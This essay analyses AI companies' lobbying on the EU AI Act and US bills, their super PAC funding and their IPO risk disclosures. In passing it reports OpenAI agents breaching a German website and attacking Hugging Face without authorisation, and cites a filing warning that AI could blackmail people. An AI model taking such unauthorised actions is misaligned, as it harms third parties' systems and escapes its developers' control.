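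OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views, which fits the Commission source's account that officials left the June meeting without knowing what the company wanted. But such a request explains only why OpenAI wrote to them, and the company could still have told them that its next models would need stricter rules than GPT-3.

Leufer said that OpenAI boasts of its safety practices and asks politicians to regulate it, but refuses when they propose to make those practices a legal minimum. This is partly wrong, because OpenAI was willing to put some of its practices into law. Two of the conditions in its proposed exemption were assessing misuse and acting against it, which it said it already did. It was also willing to rely on a legal duty to disclose AI-generated content.

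Leufer is right about most of the rest. OpenAI described how it reviewed customers who signed up, monitored their applications, and banned images of specific people, but its proposed text required none of this. It accepted some duties in exchange for avoiding heavier ones. The text did not require an outside check on whether a provider's precautions were reasonable, or a report to a regulator. OpenAI wanted to keep its practices voluntary, apart from a few that it could largely assess for itself.

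Critics' broader charge against the industry goes further than the documents show. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, companies publicly called for regulation but privately resisted "any form of regulation of foundation models". OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported making foundation models a separate category. Microsoft welcomed Parliament's approach as more targeted than the Council's, although it also asked lawmakers to delete references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Google comes closest to the description, since it publicly worked with the Commission on a voluntary pact to cover the years before the Act applied while privately opposing the tier for the most advanced models.

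### The Code of Practice

The EU left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, uses interviews and leaked papers to describe the lobbying over the Code.

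The EU's AI Office invited model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, to separate workshops with the drafters. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources told the two groups that these organisations did not receive the minutes either. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

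Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked national governments to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that developers must address to an optional list, and the drafters did so in the third version. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl take the identical wording as proof of coordination, though both companies might have copied a trade association's text. The drafters also weakened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts".

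These requests do not contradict what developers say about catastrophic dangers, since the Code kept nuclear risks and the loss of human oversight on the mandatory list. An unnamed member of a non-profit organisation told the two groups that the industry had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies seem to have fought hardest over copyright, which hardly appears in their safety messages. Corporate Europe Observatory had argued in 2023 that the industry's focus on existential risk distracts from the harm AI already does. The changes to the Code are consistent with both that suspicion and a sincere belief among developers that catastrophes matter most.

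Developers again had allies in the US government, which sent the Commission a letter against the Code (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025), and in European industry, which broadly thought that the Act and its Code went too far (Chatham House, *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). On the other side, a group of MEPs complained that the early drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed (ANSA, *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech*, 2025). Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said of the final version that model providers had "obtained important concessions", but that MEPs had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*).

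OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and it made much the same objection in public, saying that the Code went beyond the Act.

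Meta's consistency shows only that it was open about its objections, not that it was more careful than the companies that signed. Refusing to sign also created a burden, because a developer that does not sign must do extensive work to prove that it complies in another way, according to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. This suggests that Meta either expected the Code to be even more burdensome or placed a high value on resisting it.

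Signing the Code is also weak evidence that a developer is safe. The Commission needed the largest companies to sign, so the drafters had a reason to ask for no more than those companies would accept. Mistral signed, although Cédric O, a former French minister who had advised the company since its founding, had written in 2023 that the proposed rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. Companies with very different views signed the same document, so observers cannot use a signature to tell them apart.

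### The Omnibus of 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys apply from August 2028. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities.

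The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models. Later that month it asked more than 30 companies for information about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48, although such a request does not imply that a company broke the law. The postponement of other duties is therefore weak evidence about whether frontier developers mean what they say about the dangers of their own models.

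In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued that strict duties should depend on high-risk uses rather than on the general-purpose model itself. This would have moved most of the burden to the companies using AI for those purposes. The EU partly accepted the argument, then delayed the duties for high-risk uses by more than a year.

Google had 302 meetings with senior Commission officials and MEPs since June 2024, 22 of them about the Omnibus, according to a Financial Times count cited in Dagens PS's *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel*. Google said that the number of meetings reflected the range of new rules it has to deal with. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reports that Meta met MEPs from far-right groups 38 times in the current parliamentary term, compared with once in the previous one, and that the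 Omnibus was a priority in those meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded in January 2026 that the Omnibus was largely the result of such lobbying. According to *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, the Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft, among others, to respond to the charge, and none of the three did. It did not invite OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI says publicly, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, that it will keep strengthening its approach to compliance.

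The similarity between the demands and the amendments suggests that lobbying had an influence, but the Commission also had its own reasons to simplify regulation. The number of meetings is not a reliable measure of influence either. The environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had 431 and 410 meetings over the same period, more than Google, but largely failed to stop the EU from weakening its green rules. The titles of Google's meetings don't show what it asked for, so nobody can yet compare its private requests on the Omnibus with its public statements as closely as they can compare OpenAI's from 2022.

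### What the private forum allowed

A developer would tell a regulator that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" whether or not it was true, so officials had little reason to give the white paper's claim weight. But they could judge OpenAI's argument about the exemption without trusting the company, because anyone who reads the draft clause can see that it would have penalised companies for discovering misuse. Private lobbying can therefore be useful to officials even when the lobbyist isn't credible.

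In September 2022, OpenAI had no public campaign for licences that its private lobbying could contradict. By May 2023 it did. If it had asked for strict licences and light European duties in the same speech, senators and European officials would both have wanted to know which models it meant. Addressing them separately, and lobbying in private, let it call for strict rules in general terms in one place and object to specific rules in another without having to be that precise.

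Companies could defend private meetings by appealing to subversion, since a developer may be willing to tell officials about a weakness in its model only if hackers, rivals and customers are not listening. That could justify a closed demonstration of safety features, but it hardly justifies keeping OpenAI's white paper private, because the paper contained no technical secrets and nothing that would help an attacker.

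Freedom-of-information requests later revealed the paper to the audience that had missed it, but Perrigo published his article on 20 June 2023, six days after Parliament's vote and too late to affect it. Suppose a company gains 3 by privately asking for light duties, but loses 5 if newspapers reveal the request before a vote and only 2 if they reveal it afterwards. The company will make the request even if it is certain that the documents will come out after the vote. If the documents are sure to come out at some point, the company will hold back only if the chance that they come out before the vote is above one in three.

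Disclosure in the EU is rarely that fast. Margarida da Silva asked the Commission for its exchanges with OpenAI on 4 May 2023. The correspondence in da Silva's *Exchanges with OpenAI* shows that the Commission repeatedly missed its own deadlines and released the documents only after she had appealed in September and the last extended deadline, 10 November, had passed. The Commission's copy of the white paper was registered on 11 May, a week after her request, so officials may not have formally filed it until someone asked.

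Other requests worked better. In response to Maximilian Henning's request, *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI*, the Commission released minutes of the company's meeting that day with the staff of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager. Corporate Europe Observatory published the Google, Microsoft and Meta papers from Sweden in November 2023, while negotiators were still arguing about foundation models, so lawmakers could compare the companies' private demands with their public statements before the final deal.

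Parliament is still the largest gap in the public record. Freedom-of-information requests cannot reveal what lobbyists told individual MEPs. MEPs must report their meetings, but the Financial Times found errors and omissions in their reports. Unless an MEP describes a meeting, as van Sparrentak did, the record usually shows little more than that it took place. This is true of most of OpenAI's meetings in March 2023.

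## AI bills and election spending in the United States

In the United States, companies often announce their positions on bills, and the Federal Election Commission publishes donations to super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. This evidence is easier to find than what OpenAI asked of the EU in 2022, which outsiders learned only through a freedom-of-information request. However, it is often hard to tell whose views a donation expresses.

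### SB 1047 and later state bills

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess catastrophic risks and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, the company argued that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency fifteen months earlier, so OpenAI was at least consistent about which government should act. But Congress had not created the agency, and SB 1047 was much closer to becoming law than any federal equivalent.

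Anthropic wrote to Californian lawmakers in July 2024 that it would support the bill if they changed it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and to let the attorney general sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, not merely because a developer's precautions were poor. Wiener accepted much of this. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

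Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so detailed rules would soon be out of date, while the threat of lawsuits would give developers a reason to find out. But lawsuits after the event deter least for the accidents Anthropic considers most dangerous, because no company can pay more than it owns. Anthropic's amendments weakened the part of the bill best suited to preventing the accidents the company warns about most.

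Anthropic's record on later state bills is closer to its public message, with some exceptions. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it in September 2025. But in June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act, which had similar aims, because he thought large fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies.

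Lobbying totals don't show whether a company asked for stricter or lighter AI rules. Companies must report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly became more active in Washington in 2024. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. These totals leave out lobbying in California, so they don't cover SB 1047.

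### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and stronger cybersecurity. He wanted the rules to apply only to the few well-resourced companies that build the most capable models, and said OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted.

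He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, two of which Newsom signed the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. An endorsement this late cannot strengthen a bill and does little to help it pass.

The bills also require fairly little of OpenAI. SB 813 sets up a way to designate qualified assessors of AI risk but does not itself require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, and AB 1864 regulates companies that make synthetic DNA. Only SB 1119, which requires age checks, risk assessments and audits for children's use of companion chatbots, would place substantial duties on a company like OpenAI.

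Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He was less forthcoming about SB 53, which he listed among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". In August 2025, while the legislature was still considering the bill, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers avoid a separate Californian regime, rather than endorsing one. It asked him to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

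One of his requests would have burdened OpenAI itself. He wanted developers to have to promptly notify other organisations when a model breaches their security and gains unauthorised access to protected systems. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Critics can fairly ask why OpenAI needed a law to tell people. However, a company that wants its competitors to follow the same rule may hesitate to follow it alone. The proposal is also more specific than a general call for safety.

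The most important question about any federal law is whether it would let the government stop a release. In 2023 Altman wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, the main federal body for frontier safety. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* (2026), the blueprint would let a federal body assess models and recommend changes, but not approve or block them. If so, OpenAI asked for weaker federal oversight in 2026 than Altman had in 2023, although its models had become far more capable.

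OpenAI's language has since become stronger again. In September Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should "slow or stop". Jolyen reports that Lehane's 4 November essay called for ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. This could mean a government veto, or only a duty on developers to keep an off switch, as the bill OpenAI opposed in 2024 would have required.

### Leading the Future

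Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, according to Gizmodo. This super PAC opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported in October that the group was spending millions on at least 48 House and Senate races. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group a combined $50 million.

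The Brockmans gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. Some accounts therefore put their political giving at $50 million, but only half of that went to Leading the Future.

Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores conflicts most clearly with OpenAI's stated views. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and then ran for Congress. Lehane lists the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped to fund, pledged to spend millions to keep Bores out of Congress, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Bores lost his primary.

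At the end of September 2026, Brockman signed the White House accord on AI safety on OpenAI's behalf. Six companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". His signature is consistent with his donation, though Reuters contrasts the two, because the accord is voluntary and someone who opposes binding rules has good reason to sign a voluntary one. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026) reports that Trump said after meeting the executives that the industry should police itself. The donation is harder to reconcile with Lehane's call for mandatory rules. Anthropic also signed the accord, although it funds the other side in the elections, so signing it shows little about what a company wants from Congress.

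Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second half never arrived. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", because the group kept reflecting on the company and had become a distraction. This became public only at the end of September, when The New York Times obtained the message.

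The withdrawal shows that the association had become a problem, but not that Brockman had changed his mind about regulation. He had said in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, but in his message to staff he gave distraction, not policy, as his reason for withdrawing. He has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

### Was the gift personal?

OpenAI has consistently described the Brockmans' gift as personal. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) adds that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the company has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, does not direct Leading the Future, and has no insight into its operations.

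This is partly right, since employees can hold views that differ from their employer's, and some of OpenAI's staff pooled money for a rival group. Treating every executive's donation as a company statement would also make OpenAI responsible for contradictory views.

But Brockman is not an ordinary employee. He signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, and he has connected his political giving to the company's mission, which he called "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures". Donors with a stake in OpenAI also gave much of Leading the Future's money, and the company's statement doesn't name any of the group's positions that OpenAI rejects. OpenAI could have said it disagreed with the campaign against Bores. Outsiders would have learned more from that than from the general disclaimer, because it would have strained OpenAI's relations with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz.

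Messengers like these matter because they can remove the restraint that comes with speaking publicly. Suppose a company would gain 2 if candidates came to fear the consequences of supporting strict rules, but would lose 3 if the public blamed it for the threat. It would not make the threat in its own name. If an executive or investor pays for the threat instead, and the public blames the company with probability r, the company gains 2 − 3r on average, which is positive as long as r is below two thirds.

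A company lowers r by disowning the messenger. Brockman's complaint that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" is what one would expect after r had risen. No public evidence shows that he and OpenAI planned this, but a company can benefit from an executive's spending without planning it.

Intermediary groups make it harder for voters to connect a message with its source. Leading the Future supports Republicans through another super PAC, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements for a national AI standard. A voter who sees an American Mission advertisement has to trace it through Leading the Future and the Brockmans to reach OpenAI.

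A company can also speak through a more sympathetic messenger. OpenAI has funded a child-safety coalition in California, where it supported a measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Lawmakers would probably discount OpenAI's own views on how strict chatbot rules should be, but they may trust a coalition concerned with children, and they can't discount its views in the same way if they don't know who funds it. In its June statement, OpenAI said that advocacy groups should be "honest about whom they represent" and criticised astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement. By that standard, the coalition should tell every lawmaker it approaches that OpenAI funds it.

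### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sideline" while governments made AI policy, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. By October its donations had reached at least $40 million, Reuters reports. Public First Action supports stricter AI rules and opposes federal laws that would override state laws.

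| Recipient | Main AI donors | What it works for |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | One national framework; candidates friendly to the industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, at least $40 million | Stricter rules; no federal override of state laws |
| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta, $45 million, of which it got back $22 million | Candidates friendly to AI |
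| Meta's Californian group | Meta, $20 million, of which it got back $3 million | The same in California |

Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The contribution still helps campaigns indirectly, because paying for education frees other donors' money for them. In North Carolina, a PAC in the Public First network spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee through a Democratic primary, and she now sits on a five-member AI commission that the party's House leader set up. Common Dreams reports that The Lever, an investigative news site, counts her among several commissioners who received unusually large support from AI-linked donors. Anthropic's critics can object to this for the same reasons they object to Leading the Future.

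Anthropic, by contrast, gave in its own name, and its money supports roughly the policies it advocates in public. That makes its statements about regulation more believable but doesn't show that its motives are unselfish, since David Sacks's theory of regulatory capture predicts the same donations.

Meta's political spending also matches its public position, which is much less favourable to regulation. It openly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and put $65 million into PACs to support AI-friendly candidates. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) reports that Meta got $25 million of this back in the summer of 2026 and called the refunds "adjustments". The remaining $40 million is about as much as Anthropic gave to the other side.

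A candidate in a state considering an AI law can therefore work out what both companies want. Mark Zuckerberg also signed the White House accord, which fits Meta's record because the accord is not binding.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Most of the spending in the dispute concerns pre-emption. The industry says fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China, while its opponents fear that Congress would block state laws and replace them with little or nothing.

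In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane warned that a patchwork of laws would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies. This concern is reasonable, although the main state laws apply only to large developers. There is also some basis for the fear that the federal government will block state laws without replacing them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state AI laws without passing a federal safety law, but the Senate removed the provision. That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. The tech industry welcomed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), even though no federal rules came with it.

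In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government get relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. This was close to what critics fear, because it would have overridden binding rules in exchange for voluntary ones. By September 2026, OpenAI was instead asking for mandatory federal rules and telling states to keep legislating until Congress passed them.

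Amodei called pre-emption "too blunt" when Congress was considering the freeze, but he did not reject it altogether. He wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 that a federal transparency standard, once adopted, could supersede state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore disagree more about what the federal government must offer in return for overriding state laws than about whether it may override them.

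Once states have begun to legislate, a company's call for national rules is weak evidence of what it wants. A developer that would prefer no rules at all would still support a national law that replaced the state laws and was less burdensome, and so would a developer that sincerely wanted national rules. The two would differ only over a national law more burdensome than the state laws it replaced, so endorsing a strict national bill is stronger evidence of what a developer wants than asking for a national standard.

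Other choices can also distinguish companies that want uniform rules from those that want relief from regulation. A company that only wants uniformity should refuse pre-emption until the federal rules are in force, and should worry if pre-emption covers more subjects than those rules do. Accepting a national minimum that states may exceed would be strong evidence that a company wants safety rules more than relief, but refusing one proves little, because a national minimum doesn't make the rules uniform.

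Lawmakers have produced a text on which to try this test. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft. It would:

- stop states from regulating how companies build AI systems for three years, but let them regulate how people use those systems;
- require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, and to hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they follow them;
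- fine companies up to $1 million per violation per day;
- give CAISI $300 million over three years.

The audit duties and the freeze on state laws would expire together after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the draft would not leave a permanent ban on state rules after the federal rules ended. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways such as a cyberattack. The freeze could also block state laws about how companies build AI that address smaller harms, which the federal safety plans do not cover. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

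Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward" in July and said many of its provisions deserved support. In September, OpenAI backed one requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the same two sponsors. The requirement would have independent organisations judge whether a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as OpenAI's first support for a federal audit mandate, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not endorsed the whole bill.

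This is better evidence than the general call for national rules, because audits by outsiders would cost OpenAI money and reduce its control. It is still incomplete, since a company can take credit for supporting the popular part of a bill while lobbying against the part that would make it effective. An honest company could also disagree with many parts of a bill this broad, so OpenAI's specific objections matter more than the lack of a full endorsement. Critics will have a strong case if it objects to penalties or to the auditors' access, but not if it objects to unrelated provisions.

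The super PAC's choice of candidates does not make clear which federal rules it wants. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported Obernolte in his June primary. Obernolte is a sponsor of the strictest federal audit rules proposed. The super PAC may want those rules, or it may accept them to get the freeze on state laws. Andy Barr, its candidate for the Senate in Kentucky, said that he supported blocking state laws, and two of its other candidates promised to oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. None of these statements, as Reuters reports them, specifies what the national law should require.

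Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, suggests that OpenAI's positions are consistent if its aim is to control who writes the rules. That aim would explain its dislike of SB 1047 and its enthusiasm for a federal framework based on its own blueprint. It doesn't fit the September endorsements as well, because other people wrote those bills and OpenAI accepted them late. But accepting them required little of OpenAI, so the endorsements are not strong evidence against Stan's reading.

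### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports, citing WIRED, that most of the candidates the super PAC Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, although dozens of its other candidates won. Its biggest disappointment was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting her.

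Neither side's record shows how much influence its money bought. Leading the Future and Public First mostly avoided supporting candidates directly in the general election and concentrated on primaries in safe seats, where the winner is almost certain to reach Congress. A group that supports likely winners will have a good record even if its money doesn't change any results. It may still gain access to the winners, and its spending may frighten other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Bores's defeat may have had this effect on other candidates, regardless of the results in November.

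Two days before the election, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI would start a policy campaign right after the vote to align itself with the new Washington. Lehane's team had been collecting new and repackaged proposals since August. They included "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, and a harder push in Congress during the weeks before new members take their seats on 3 January.

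The campaign began on schedule on election night, when Altman posted that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this should "ultimately constrain AI progress". Lehane's essay followed the next day. The day after that, OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure of future data centres that it owns and operates, according to Gil's *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*. Data centres had been a major issue in the election. The promise is more informative than Altman's post because officials can check the electricity bills, but it leaves out data centres that other companies own.

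Lehane says OpenAI's urgency is a response to rapidly advancing capabilities. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a political one. OpenAI began endorsing stricter rules before the election, but after its models had attacked Hugging Face, while it was preparing to sell shares, and when polls already favoured Democrats. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned OpenAI's support for strong safety standards because the company had opposed earlier proposals.

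Its plea for Congress to act before adjourning in December is just as ambiguous. A company that feared its own technology would want a law quickly, but so would one that feared the next Congress, because Republicans still control the current one and would probably pass lighter rules. Their positions would differ in January, when a Democratic Congress could offer a stricter bill and the company that feared its technology would still have reason to want a law.

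## Statements that carry legal liability

When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, buyers can sue it over what it told them. Altman risked little more than his reputation with his election-night post, but a false claim in a share prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars. California and the EU have also begun to penalise some false statements about AI safety. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into the developers.

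### Why a prospectus lists so many risks

An S-1 contains the prospectus, in which a company describes itself to potential buyers of its shares. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document contained a false statement about an important fact when it took effect, or left out a fact that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care.

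Buyers can recover at most what they lost relative to the offering price. In November 2026, Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). If the price fell to $60 because a serious falsehood came to light, claims could in theory reach about $22.5 billion.

The threat of lawsuits matters because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews registration statements but does not vouch for them. Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

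Fear of being sued also makes companies list very remote risks. Suppose omitting a risk that later comes true would cost a company $1 billion, while adding a paragraph about it costs $10,000 in lawyers' time and slightly more nervous buyers. The company should then list every risk with a chance above 1 in 100,000. Companies facing a 20 percent chance of disaster and a 1 in 1,000 chance will both include the paragraph, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

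To make the lists of risks more useful, the SEC requires companies whose risk section is longer than 15 pages to add a summary of no more than two pages. The summary should be more informative than the full list, because including one risk in it leaves less room for others.

A frontier developer's statements about what it has already done differ from its warnings and are among the most reliable it makes. If it falsely writes that it postponed a project, it has told investors something untrue that can be checked, and it has gained very little.

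Legal liability is least effective at making companies disclose the worst risk, human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue over a prospectus that omitted it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its technology killed everyone. A company has a legal reason to mention extinction mainly because fear of it could bring new laws, resignations or lost customers. This helps explain why Anthropic so often ends a warning about AI by saying that it could harm the business.

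### Whose warning it is

Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors run to more than 70,000 words, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. They cover staff, taxes, copyright and the possibility that governments will one day treat Claude as sentient, which could raise questions of consent and "digital slavery". SpaceX's risk factors took up 38 pages. The difference could reflect greater dangers at Anthropic, more cautious lawyers, or the need to be consistent with what Anthropic had said about danger for years.

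In its best-known warning, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. It adds that such concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers ...". It does not say whether it shares these concerns as a company or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

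One possible reason Anthropic reports other people's concerns about catastrophe, rather than stating the risk itself, is that people other than shareholders might sue. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A flat statement that Claude might cause a catastrophe would help those plaintiffs prove that Anthropic knew, while silence would help shareholders sue if a catastrophe happened. Reporting other people's concerns gives Anthropic some protection against both.

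Anthropic's own staff also limited what it could leave out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, had publicly put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Before the filing became public, the website The State of AI argued that if Anthropic played the danger down, one of its current scientists would be on record contradicting it. The phrase "within our organization" largely avoids that problem. Hubinger's public statement seems to have made Anthropic's later statement to investors more complete, though the filing still doesn't give the company's own estimate of the danger, if it has one.

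### Four comparisons

The prospectus allows a comparison between what Anthropic says under threat of a lawsuit and what it says elsewhere.

Anthropic warns investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that a model used to develop its successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". But Mowshowitz reads the filing as presenting the use of AI to build AI, which he calls "closing the loop", as the core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. On his reading, investors hear about the danger as a downside of the plan.

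On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei gave the public a different emphasis. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future", and asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Safety and security work would be exempt.

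The two messages are compatible. A company that expects to lose if it falls behind has good reason to want a rule that also slows its rivals, and to do less on its own. The lengths of the waits are more informative than either message. Anthropic will accept by itself a wait only a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose. Outsiders will find even the 14 days hard to check, because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety work.

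In the S-1, Anthropic said it had "recently" delayed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, "for more than a month" to protect the model better against theft. It listed this among its risks, along with a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". In the November essay, Amodei described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches complains that the same delay was presented to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

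The complaint is fair about the presentation, but Anthropic had already made the claim where a lie could bring a lawsuit, so it probably did move the start date. Nobody outside the company knows how firm the original date was, though, and a delay to improve security against thieves would also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay came out. Index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay.

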